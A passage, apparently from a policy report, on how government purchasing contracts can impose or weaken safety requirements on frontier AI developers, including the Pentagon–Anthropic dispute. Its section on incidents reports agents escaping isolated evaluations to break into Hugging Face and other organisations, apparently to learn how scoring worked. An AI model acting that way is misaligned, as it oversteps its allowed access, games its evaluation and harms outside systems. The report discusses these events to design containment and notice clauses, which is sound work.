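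A certificate covers a particular version of a module. If the supplier patches a security hole, the patched module is a new version without a certificate. Validation has often taken more than a year. In the meantime, an agency has to choose between using the certified version with a known flaw and breaking the rule by using the safer, patched one.

NIST eventually created a quicker route for patches that fix publicly listed vulnerabilities, with testing limited to what had changed. FedRAMP, the cloud security programme, went further in 2025 by letting cloud providers favour an updated version of a validated module over the exact version on the certificate. Both exceptions provide a little less assurance about the new version in order to fix a vulnerability that attackers may already know about.

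An AI contract that names an exact model version can delay urgent safety fixes. Suppose users discover a phrase that makes a model ignore its safeguards. If the contract forbids any change until a laboratory has rerun the tests, a supplier that follows the contract has to leave the flaw unfixed for weeks. The model clause therefore has an exception for emergencies. The exception should cover only changes that add protection, and the laboratory should test the new version afterwards, because a hurried fix can break something else.

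### Sorting requirements by how fast they age

Most of these remedies work best on part of a specification. A drafter can sort the parts by rereading each requirement while imagining a model with ten times the time horizon. A rule that the laboratory may have no financial interest in the result would still make sense, but a rule that fails any model able to break into five simulated networks might fail every model on the market.

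| Requirement | How fast it ages | Where it belongs | When to review it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tester's independence, access and right to publish | Slowly | Statute, or the main text of a standard | Every five years |
| Record-keeping, named officers, protection for whistleblowers | Slowly | Statute, or the main text of a standard | Every five years |
| What counts as an incident, or as a change to the model | Moderately, as new kinds of product appear | A standard that the committee can amend separately | Every year |
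| Security measures for model weights | Moderately, as attackers improve | A standard or technical specification | Every year, and after a serious theft |
| Test suite, harness, settings and scoring | Fast | An annex, or a contract schedule | Every four to eight months, and when models reach the limit of the suite |
| The score that counts as a failure | Fast | The same annex, with the regulator's approval | With every new edition of the suite |

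The review periods in the table are judgments, but the four-to-eight-month range for tests follows from the formula if the horizon is allowed to grow two- to fourfold between editions.

A legislature can decide how much danger is tolerable, because that judgment goes out of date slowly. But the test score that corresponds to that level of danger changes with every edition of the test. Experts can revise the score without reopening the political question, provided they have to explain how the new score represents the same level of danger.

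Companies can use a similar division when preparing for standards that don't exist yet. CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025) advises clients to focus on "durable measures" such as data governance, risk management, documentation and bias testing, so that later changes to the standards require only small adjustments. The first three fit the slow group well. Bias testing belongs partly in both groups, because the test data will need updating even though the duty to test will last.

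The requirements in the table that stay current longest are mostly about how an organisation behaves, while those that go out of date fastest are mostly about what the model can do. A government that wants rules it can leave alone for five years will therefore tend to end up with process requirements, under which a careful company can be certified even if its model is dangerous. Keeping performance requirements in force means paying people to revise them indefinitely, so each one needs a budget for the next edition of its test.

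A drafter should also decide what happens if the revision is late. Under the AI Act, late standards led to later duties, so delay helped the companies that the duties would have covered. A test annex could reverse that incentive. If the responsible body hasn't confirmed or replaced the current edition within eight months, every new model above a certain size would count as having crossed the threshold, and its developer would have to add safeguards before release. This rule would be crude and would sometimes burden a harmless model, so the regulator would need the power to grant exceptions. But developers, who employ many of the people who know how to build these tests, would then want the next edition to be on time.

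## How much of AI development a government purchase reaches

A developer may choose to lose a government sale rather than meet a safety test, even if the test is good, up to date and enforced. Before relying on a contract term, a government should estimate how much its business is worth to the developer and how much the term would cost the developer.

### Estimating the buyer's leverage

Anthropic is the easiest frontier developer to examine because it published its accounts before selling shares to the public in November 2026. In July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement with the Pentagon worth up to $200 million, or at most $100 million a year on average.

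Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* gives the company's 2025 revenue. The other figures in the table are run rates, which scale up revenue from a recent period, often a month, to a full year. The first two come from The Decoder's *Anthropic nears $20 billion revenue run rate despite Pentagon feud* and the last from Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Reuters reported the July figure.

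| Measure of Anthropic's revenue | Amount | $100 million as a share | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full year 2025 | $4.59 billion | 2.2% | Annual accounts, which US rules require an auditor to check |
| Run rate, end of 2025 | $9 billion | 1.1% | Press report, unaudited |
| Run rate, early March 2026 | Over $19 billion | 0.5% | Press report, unaudited |
| Run rate, end of July 2026 | Over $65 billion | 0.15% | One unnamed source, unaudited |
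| Run rate, 31 October 2026 | $81 billion | 0.12% | Share-sale filing, unaudited |

The July figure is plausible, because Anthropic later reported revenue of $16.96 billion for the third quarter, a rate of about $68 billion a year. By October the company's daily revenue was more than the Pentagon's entire $200 million.

Purchases by other agencies add little to the government's reach. Government agency contracts bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. Five customers accounted for about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, as Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*. On average, each of the five was worth at least five times as much as all the agencies together. The true public share may be somewhat higher, since some agencies use Claude through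 contractors or cloud companies.

A small customer can still get a cheap term. A developer that considers only money will accept a term if:

profit from the buyer + indirect benefits > cost of complying

Suppose Anthropic made a profit of $50 million a year on the Pentagon's $100 million. It would pay $600,000 for the cyber test to keep that business. But suppose it expected to fail, and failing would delay a new model by a month and cost the company 5% of that month's revenue, or about $340 million at the October run rate. If half of that would have been profit, Anthropic would lose $170 million to protect $50 million, so it would refuse the term unless the indirect benefits were worth at least $120 million. A buyer of this size can therefore probably get a company to run a test, but not to delay a model.

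Under some government contracts, the buyer has almost no payment to withhold. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies their assistants for $1. If the GSA clause applied to a $1 order, it would cap removal costs at 25 cents. Developers clearly don't make such offers for the money, so a buyer also has to estimate what else developers get from them.

### What revenue share misses

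The government's treatment of a supplier can affect the supplier's private sales. In early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk during a dispute over limits on military use, and some commercial deals suffered. AllMind AI's *Anthropic Claims Pentagon Feud Could Cost It Billions* lists a paused deal worth $15 million, two financial firms that refused to sign deals worth a combined $80 million without a right to cancel, and a customer that cut a $10 million deal in half. Together, these put about $100 million in doubt, as much as Anthropic's Pentagon agreement could pay in an average year.

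Anthropic's executives gave these examples while the company was suing over the designation, so they had reason to emphasise the damage. Growth elsewhere soon far exceeded the damage, and Anthropic's revenue run rate rose from about $19 billion when the dispute became public to more than four times that by the end of October.

Classified work can be worth more to a developer than the fee, because it offers users and problems that the developer can't find elsewhere. But it can also weaken the buyer's position, because an agency with a single supplier can't easily threaten to leave. Until shortly before the dispute, Anthropic provided the only AI system that could run in the Pentagon's classified cloud, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026).

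The government can also put pressure on a developer through other government contractors, and the amount of pressure depends on whether a rule covers only those contractors' government work or their whole business. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Vows Legal Fight Against Pentagon Sanction in AI Feud* reports that Anthropic had to stop working with Palantir, a military contractor, while Microsoft concluded that it could keep working with Anthropic on non-defence projects. According to Fortune (2026), Amazon, Google and Nvidia might have had to sell their stakes in Anthropic under a broader reading of the law, although many legal analysts doubted that it went that far.

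Governments may have the most leverage through cloud companies. Amazon's and Google's marketplaces handled 47% of Anthropic's sales in 2025, as Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026) reports. If governments persuaded both companies to require the cyber test for every model they offer, the requirement would cover nearly half of Anthropic's sales. Both companies want government cloud contracts, so they might agree. But they also own stakes in Anthropic and sell their own models, so they would have reasons to ask for a weak test.

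### Does public purchasing change private markets?

Supporters of procurement rules hope that private buyers will copy them. CSET claims that the US government's position as a major customer effectively made its cybersecurity framework a "de facto standard" worldwide. CSET cites NIST's summary of public comments on the framework, but that summary can't separate the effect of government purchasing from other reasons to use the framework, such as its being free and helpful.

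Better evidence comes from construction. In *Government Green Procurement Spillovers*, Simcoe and Toffel (2014) studied California cities that required their own new buildings to meet an environmental standard, usually the nonprofit US Green Building Council's LEED certification. The rules didn't apply to private developers.

Simcoe and Toffel used data on 735 cities from 2001 to 2008 to match 26 cities that adopted such a rule with 180 that didn't. They matched cities on population and on the share of cars that were Toyota Priuses, a rough measure of residents' concern for the environment. They left out the four largest cities, which had no suitable match.

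Cities with a rule gained 2.1 more private LEED registrations than matched cities for each year the rule had existed. Simcoe and Toffel call this a 30% increase, relative to an average total of 7.4 over the whole period. The number of local LEED-accredited architects, builders and other professionals rose by 22%, but this is significant only at the 10% level.

Private registrations were 12% higher in cities that bordered an adopter but had no rule of their own. This is some evidence against the possibility that the results arose because city officials also favored green projects when they issued building permits.

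It is harder to rule out that the adopting cities were already changing. When Simcoe and Toffel compared cities before and after adoption, they found a positive but not statistically significant effect in the adopting cities. The effect was significant in neighbouring cities, but professionals there were already gaining accreditation faster than those in matched cities before the rules took effect.

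Simcoe and Toffel's preferred explanation is that the rules broke a deadlock in which property developers were waiting for architects to learn the standard, while architects were waiting for developers to want it. The effect was no larger in greener cities, which counts against the idea that the rules worked mainly by publicising LEED.

Corts (2010), whose work Simcoe and Toffel build on, found something similar for cars. When governments bought vehicles that could run on either petrol or ethanol, more local filling stations began to sell ethanol. Private drivers needed those stations to get much use from an ethanol car.

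Only some of the conditions behind the LEED result hold for frontier AI.

| Condition | Green buildings | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| The government is a large customer | Yes. It accounts for 26% of US spending on maintenance and repair construction | No. Agencies provide under 1% of Anthropic's revenue |
| Private buyers gain from the standard | Yes. Certified buildings earn 3% to 5% more rent | Partly. Customers want their data protected, but a cyberattack test mostly protects other people |
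| Compliance is cheap | Often. Extra design and paperwork cost about $30,000 for a typical project, though materials could add more | A test is cheap, but delaying a release is not |
| The standard is still new | Yes | Yes |
| Specialists are waiting for demand | Yes, architects and engineers | Probably, testing laboratories |

Simcoe and Toffel warn against applying their results where the government's share of purchases is small. The most plausible spillover for AI is therefore in testing. A few public contracts that required testing by an approved laboratory could let that laboratory hire staff and build test networks, and a bank could then ask for the same reports. Those contracts are much less likely to lead a developer to hold back a profitable model.

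Government purchasing can reach further in AI than in construction, because a test before release protects every customer of the same model, while a green town hall doesn't make other buildings greener. Safeguards are easier to vary from customer to customer. A developer could give the government stronger filters without changing anyone else's, and Anthropic already had a separate product for government users, Claude Gov.

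Private buyers may also start requiring a certificate without getting the improvement it is meant to show. LEED mainly rewards design features, and the evidence that certified buildings cost less to run is mixed. Companies could start asking their suppliers for ISO/IEC 42001 certificates without any model becoming safer. A pass mark can even discourage suppliers from doing better than the minimum. If a model fails the cyber test when it can break into five networks, a developer whose model can break into four gains nothing by reducing that to one.

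### Incidents that no purchase covered

In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an evaluation of their hacking ability. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR judged that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the evaluation's scoring program worked.

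On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, one of them internal, had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April. Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems.

In both cases the harm came from a developer's own testing, not from a product that a government had bought. The GSA clause would have helped little in either case, because its incident notice requirement covers only models used in the contract. An agency using ChatGPT could have suspended its use after the attack on Hugging Face, but it had no contractual right to stop the evaluation or inspect the test environment.

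The model clause for the cyber test would have failed too. It covers the version a contractor plans to supply but not how a developer runs its own experiments. It also creates a similar risk, because it requires a laboratory to let a model without safeguards attack simulated networks. If the laboratory connects one of those networks to the internet by mistake, the test could cause the harm it is meant to prevent. A buyer that requires such a test therefore also has to specify how the laboratory will contain the model.

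### Terms that follow the company

To reach these incidents, a contract has to cover the developer's conduct outside the product it sells. One way is an eligibility condition, which a company must meet across its whole business before it can win public contracts. For example, a law Congress passed in 2018 bars agencies from contracting with companies that use certain Huawei or ZTE equipment as an essential part of any system, even one unrelated to their government work.

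Another way is a contractual duty on how the developer builds and tests models. A buyer could add three paragraphs to the model clause:

8. Whenever the developer or its affiliates let a model act on a computer during training or testing, they shall isolate that computer from outside systems, except for connections that an independent assessor has approved. This applies to every model, including those that the developer has not released.
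9. The developer shall notify the Buyer if any of its models enters an outside system without permission. It shall do so within 72 hours of when it learns of the entry or, if earlier, of when a competent developer would have learned of it.
10. After a breach of paragraph 8 or 9, the Buyer may stop placing orders until the assessor confirms that the developer has fixed the cause.

The Contractor would also need the developer's agreement to these paragraphs. Without the word "affiliates", a developer might move its experiments to a sister company. Paragraph 9 might have brought Anthropic's incidents to light sooner if better monitoring would have revealed them in the spring.

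#### Legal objections

US agencies need legal authority for terms that cover more than the purchase itself. In 2022 and 2023, three federal appeals courts ruled against a requirement that federal contractors have their staff vaccinated against Covid-19, reasoning that the president's purchasing powers probably didn't extend that far. Palantir has questioned GSA's authority to issue its much narrower clause, so a company-wide duty would be more legally secure if Congress passed it.

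A statute would also last longer than a presidential order. A 1965 order banned employment discrimination by federal contractors, generally across their whole workforce, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Federal law can also limit the conditions American states place on their purchases. In 1986 the US Supreme Court struck down a Wisconsin law that barred the state from buying from companies that repeatedly broke federal labour law. The court treated the ban as regulation rather than ordinary purchasing, and ruled that federal law overrode it. A state's company-wide AI condition could be struck down for the same reason if Congress passed a national AI law that excluded state rules.

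The EU's ban on demands about a bidder's general corporate policy is a serious obstacle to paragraph 8. A buyer could reply that the developer produces the purchased model on the same computers that run the agents. Agents that escape from a test environment may be able to alter the product's code or training data, so isolating them protects the purchase. That argument is reasonable for systems connected to the product but weak for an unrelated research project.

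EU buyers can also exclude a company for grave professional misconduct that calls its integrity into question. This rule covers the whole company, but buyers can use it only after the misconduct has happened, and the company can regain eligibility by showing that it has fixed the problem. A buyer might also struggle to prove that a misconfigured test was grave misconduct rather than a mistake.

#### Commercial objections

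A company-wide duty costs the developer the same whether the buyer spends $1 million or $1 billion. If isolating every test and training run cost 0.2% of revenue, Anthropic would pay about $160 million a year at its October run rate, more than the Pentagon agreement could bring in. A developer that wanted to isolate its agents anyway would face much lower added costs, so buyers are most likely to win agreement to precautions that developers already consider sensible.

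Developers can also object that incident notices would reveal unreleased models or describe a security flaw before anyone has fixed it. The buyer can largely meet this objection by keeping the notice confidential for a fixed period. But the buyer shouldn't promise to keep the notice from the organisation whose systems the model entered, because that organisation needs to know at once.

### Open-weight models

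An agency can hold a contractor responsible for an open-weight model much as it can for a closed one. Testing may even be easier, because a testing laboratory can download the weights and try to remove the safeguards without asking the publisher for access. If the model fails, the agency can refuse to use it.

The publisher of an open-weight model may not notice when an agency refuses to buy it. If the publisher gives the weights away and a contractor earns the fees, the agency has no payment to withhold from the publisher. Some publishers also sell hosting or support, which gives a buyer more influence over them. But once anyone can download the weights, refusing to buy the model doesn't stop an attacker from getting them.

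A government buyer could still influence the next release by announcing that it will use only open-weight models that an approved laboratory tested before publication. A publisher that wants governments to adopt its models might agree to the testing. This incentive is weakest for a publisher that wants only attention or wide private use.

### Developers that do not sell to governments

A purchase contract has no direct effect on a company that doesn't want the sale. Safe Superintelligence, an American AI laboratory, announced at its launch in 2024 that its first product would be a safe superintelligence and that it would do nothing else until then. A developer with that plan could train a dangerous model for years without any customer who could impose safety requirements.

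A developer's nationality can have the same effect. The GSA clause's preference for American systems gives Chinese developers less reason to meet its other terms, since they have little chance of winning the contract. The Chinese government may be an important customer for them, but it would have to choose to require the safety test.

Even a regular supplier can keep its most capable model for internal use and sell the government an older one. The government can ask for a promise about the internal model, as in paragraph 8, but the supplier can refuse and keep using the model.

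Governments have powers over these developers that don't depend on buying anything from them. The Illinois audit law, for example, applies to large frontier developers whoever their customers are. The US Commerce Department used another such power in June 2026, when it imposed worldwide export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Mint reports that Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers to be sure of complying, and redeployed them after the department lifted the restrictions.

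## When the government buyer wants fewer safeguards

A government can use a contract to remove a safeguard as well as to add one. In early 2026, the Pentagon tried to make Anthropic drop two limits on how the military could use Claude. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon excluded the company from military work.

### Two restrictions and a deadline

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The military's usage policy was looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). But the policy always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means letting the model kill without a human decision.

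These restrictions were hard to enforce even while both sides accepted them. Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude, so it would have learned of a breach only if someone had told it. It also had no technical means of blocking a prohibited use.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic for a new contract term that would let it use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, which concerned lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services.

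A military operation worsened the dispute. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised concerns about Claude's use in an operation that press reports identified as the January capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. In the California court's milder account, an unnamed Anthropic executive had made a comment to a software vendor, and Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use.

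On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, because the designation implied that Claude was a danger and compelling its supply implied that it was indispensable. Amodei refused on 26 February. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

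The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. On 3 March he made formal designations under two laws. The following morning Emil Michael, the official negotiating for the Pentagon, sent Amodei new contract wording and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon still ordered its staff that week to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

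### What rival suppliers accepted

OpenAI signed its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the announcement. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the deal "definitely rushed", according to Olivier Alais, a fellow at Harvard's Carr Center for Human Rights Policy. Alais thought the deal's safeguards looked similar to Anthropic's.

The similarity was partly superficial. The extract OpenAI published allowed the model to be used for all lawful purposes, but barred it from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. The Pentagon can rewrite its own policy, so it could narrow that limit without OpenAI's agreement. OpenAI added firmer wording on domestic surveillance a few days later. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff, though he was not a neutral judge, because OpenAI was a rival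 that had replaced his company.

Alais writes that other large AI companies had already accepted the Pentagon's terms. Hegseth had told Anthropic in the February meeting that he had many other vendors. One developer's restriction gave the public little protection while its competitors would sell without it.

### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic challenged the designations in separate courts because Hegseth had used separate laws.

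| | California district court, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | 10 U.S.C. 3252, which covers national security systems | 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of a 2018 law on federal supply chains |
| Who can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What creates it | Sabotage, malicious insertion of unwanted functions, or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious insertion of unwanted functions, data extraction, or other manipulation |
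| Does motive matter? | Yes | No |
| Did the Pentagon retaliate for speech? | Yes | No |
| Did Anthropic get a fair process? | No, it should have had one before losing its rights | Yes, prompt notice and a chance to contest the decision were enough |
| Result | The designation is unlawful | The designation stands |

#### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic's conduct did not meet the definition in section 3252. The Pentagon set out its whole rationale in a four-page memorandum, claiming that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The evidence showed that it couldn't, because Anthropic has no access to a model after delivering it, and any new version must pass the Pentagon's own evaluation before anyone uses it. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

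The Pentagon's remaining argument was that it could not trust Anthropic, a claim it based partly on the company's statements to the press. Lin held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it. She pointed out that officials had kept negotiating after the designation and later discussed work on Anthropic's Mythos model, which made little sense if they believed the company was a saboteur.

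She also found that Hegseth had no authority to ban all commercial dealings with Anthropic, which she called a "secondary boycott". The government's lawyers had already backed away from the ban. According to Wiley Rein's summary, *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, they said military contractors could still use Claude in work for other customers.

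Lin did not rule that the Pentagon had to accept Anthropic's restrictions. Nobody disputed that it was free to choose another supplier.

#### The D.C. Circuit ruling

The second law is broader. Two of three judges on a panel of the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit held that a supplier can create a covered risk without a bad motive. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, reasoned that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that the definition depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

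MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the two restrictions were only contract terms, but that Anthropic was "willing and able" to enforce such terms through training. The Pentagon could therefore reasonably worry that a defence system built on Claude would fail when it was needed. The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for its views on AI policy.

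The evidence for that worry was weak. The majority relied on past refusals, but the best-documented ones happened when the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The government had also dropped its claim that Anthropic could change the military version after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the court thought it was enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. The Pentagon could refuse an update that failed its tests, though tests can miss a refusal that occurs only in rare circumstances.

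Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In her view, Congress passed the law to protect government systems from threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to deal with an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. She warned that a contractor will now have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being officially labeled a national security threat.

Her reading seems closer to the law's purpose. Every software company deliberately limits what its product will do, so if "manipulate" covers any intentional design choice, almost any supplier could qualify. The majority's reading does fit the words "any person", and the Secretary must still find that the exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. But these requirements constrain the Secretary little if courts defer on both findings, and ending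 one contract was an obvious alternative to exclusion.

### After the rulings

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, either by the same panel or by the full D.C. Circuit. It argued that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). It also argued that the panel had wrongly excused the Pentagon for skipping the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires before an exclusion. Supporters of the request included former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians (Foretek, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, 2026).

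The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That is hard to accept, given how many suppliers the majority's definition could cover. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though that is a small sample. When he wrote on 20 November, the court had not announced a decision and the two sides had evidently not settled.

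*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (Weinger, 2026) reports that observers expected the government to appeal Judge Lin's ruling as well. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, written after the September decision, reports no further action in the California case.

For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and the work contractors do for it. The D.C. ruling doesn't bar the rest of the federal government from buying Anthropic's products.

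### What the second ruling means for suppliers

Many safety commitments don't limit the customer. A developer can promise to test its models, protect their weights and report incidents, and can keep those promises without taking anything away from the Pentagon. The D.C. ruling mainly threatens promises about what the model will refuse to do or what customers may use it for.

The two kinds of promise can overlap. Suppose a model fails the cyber test, and its developer meets the model clause by training it to refuse to break into networks. The Pentagon uses AI for offensive cyber operations and could argue that the refusals make the model unreliable. A drafter should anticipate this conflict, perhaps by allowing a separate version for named military users, with its own tests and strict access controls.

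Writing a restriction only into the contract, not the model, offers little protection. The majority accepted that the Pentagon could worry about a contractual limit because the developer might enforce it through training, and every frontier model developer can do that.

A supplier can still answer the complaint about unpredictability by listing the tasks its model refuses, letting the buyer test for other refusals, and promising that the buyer may keep using an unchanged version of the model for a year if the two have a dispute. These steps would weaken the claim that the model might fail without warning. If the buyer objected to the refusals themselves, the steps wouldn't help, and the supplier would have to give way, lose the sale or risk a designation.

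The third is the new danger, because a designation also affects sales to the Pentagon's contractors. A contractor choosing between two models now has a reason to prefer the one whose developer is less likely to quarrel with the government. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from a trade association for technology companies, objects to the uncertainty this creates. CCIA had supported Anthropic in court, but contractors' lawyers give similar advice. National Law Review advises contractors to look for direct and indirect uses of Anthropic's technology and to be careful about what they certify.

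The ruling doesn't make every safeguard a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon used Claude under the same two restrictions for about a year without identifying such a risk. An official decides whether to make a designation, so a supplier's exposure can change when a new official takes over.

### The "unbiased AI" rules

The Pentagon wanted a model with fewer limits. In a second case, the White House used purchasing rules to influence what models say.

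Trump's executive order of 23 July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, required agencies to buy only language models that follow two "unbiased AI principles". These are truth-seeking, which includes accuracy and admitting uncertainty, and ideological neutrality. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that models should not favour. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

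On 11 December 2025, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-26-04, which explains how to apply the order. Agencies must put the principles into their contracts for language models and make compliance material to payment, which could help the government sue under the False Claims Act. They must also collect basic documents, such as the developer's acceptable-use policy and a description of the model, and give users a way to report bad answers.

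The disclosure duties are easy to check and would be useful under any administration. Neutrality is much harder to judge. Neither document sets a test or a passing score, so suppliers have to guess which answers an official will find ideological. According to Will, companies complained about this vagueness when GSA proposed its own clause, and warned that they might have to sell to the government outside GSA. GSA softened the demand in its final clause.

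The rules can also conflict with earlier promises. The 2023 White House commitments included research on avoiding harmful bias and discrimination. A developer that kept this promise and trained its model on the results could have lost a contract under the next president. Purchasing rules also changed quickly. The Trump administration replaced the Biden administration's autumn 2024 guidance on buying AI responsibly after about six months.

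### Who should decide?

Critics of governing by contract object that the public has no part in it. Alais points out that the Pentagon and the developers negotiated rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons in private and gave affected people no formal way to contest the terms. Someone the military wrongly surveilled could not sue under Anthropic's contract and would probably never see it. He also notes that Anthropic's restriction protected only Americans.

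Procurement lawyer Jessica Tillipman of George Washington University has argued that agreements between an agency and a vendor cannot provide the public deliberation or permanence of a statute. Albert Sanchez-Graells, a procurement lawyer at the University of Bristol, doubts that public buyers can act as AI regulators, because they often lack the expertise and want the technology they are supposed to restrain. He would give the job to an independent authority. The Pentagon dispute supports his second reason, since the buyer wanted the limits removed.

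Defenders of the Pentagon reply that elected governments should decide how to use lawful powers and a company has no mandate to overrule them. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses. Commanders do need to know whether a system will work, and few people would want a missile manufacturer to approve each launch.

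This is a good argument for letting the Pentagon buy from someone else, but not for punishing the company for declining. It is also weaker when the law is out of date. A contract for "all lawful uses" permits whatever existing law permits, which may include things that were impractical before AI. For example, if an agency can lawfully buy location records on millions of people, a model could search and combine them in a way that no team of analysts could. The contract would let the agency do this before Congress has considered whether to allow it.

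The critics' argument also counts against Anthropic. Its restrictions reflected the judgment of an unelected executive, and the company could have dropped them at any time. Alais accepts this and calls such protections "discretions". The most defensible arrangement is for legislators to set the limits and for contracts to implement them. Until legislators do so, a supplier that states its limits openly and can refuse a sale is a useful but fragile check.

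### Would an independent standard have changed the outcome?

Alais thinks technical standards could give human rights protections a firmer basis, but he acknowledges that a standard like ISO/IEC 42001 constrains only those who are required to use it. So even if a standards body had published Anthropic's two restrictions as a voluntary standard in 2024, the Pentagon could still have demanded a contract without them. Under US law, agencies must generally use voluntary consensus standards, but they can depart from one if they explain why. Under the D.C. Circuit's reading, Anthropic would still have been manipulating its model even if it had been following such a standard.

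A voluntary standard adopted by every large developer might have made it harder for Hegseth to turn to another vendor or to justify singling out one company. The standard could also have set a common format for disclosing refusals, which would have eased some of the Pentagon's worry about a black box. But it wouldn't have forced the Pentagon to accept the limits, and several developers might have dropped it as soon as a large contract depended on doing so.

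A technical standard could cover part of the restriction on autonomous weapons. Amodei's main objection was that Claude was not reliable enough, and a laboratory could measure how often a model misidentifies a target under fixed conditions. The two sides could then have argued about a test result instead of trust. Someone with political authority would still have to decide what error rate is acceptable, and whether a machine should make the targeting decision at all.

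Mass surveillance is different because a perfectly accurate model might be more worrying than an unreliable one, so no performance test can settle whether the government should use AI for it. A committee of engineers has no better claim to decide that than Amodei or Hegseth.

A standard would probably have changed the outcome only if a statute had required the Pentagon to follow it. The prohibited uses would then have been unlawful, so "all lawful uses" would have excluded them without a special term. The president and the Secretary could not have waived the limits without permission from Congress, though Congress often gives the military such exceptions.

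### Signs that a purchasing rule is loosening a commitment

A government contract can weaken a safety commitment without the public knowing, since many of these contracts are confidential. Some signs are visible in draft clauses, solicitations and developers' published policies.

| Sign | Why it matters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The contract allows any lawful use and lists no exceptions | The developer's own limits stop applying | Hegseth's instruction of January 2026 |
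| The contract forbids refusals based on the supplier's policies | The buyer can override a safeguard that the developer promised to the public | GSA's draft of March 2026 |
| A limit applies only where the buyer's own policy requires it | The buyer can remove the limit by changing its policy | The autonomous-weapons term in OpenAI's agreement |
| The government's version has fewer safeguards than the public one | Published safety tests may not apply to it | Claude's looser policy for military users |
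| A supplier can weaken a safeguard first and report it later | The buyer learns of the change after using the weaker model | The seven-day notice in the GSA clause |
| The buyer punishes a refusal by more than ending the contract | Other suppliers have a reason to give way in advance | The ban on contractors' use of Claude |

The most useful routine check is to save each version of a developer's public policies and compare the wording before and after a large government award. A deleted prohibition, or a new phrase such as "except where authorised by law", is a reason to ask the developer what changed.

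Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.0, which dropped the pledge to pause, took effect on 24 February 2026, the same day that Hegseth gave the company his deadline. The timing alone is weak evidence that the Pentagon forced the change. Anthropic gave a different reason, competition from less careful developers, and the pledge had nothing to do with how the military could use Claude. Two days later the company refused to drop the restrictions that the Pentagon did care about.
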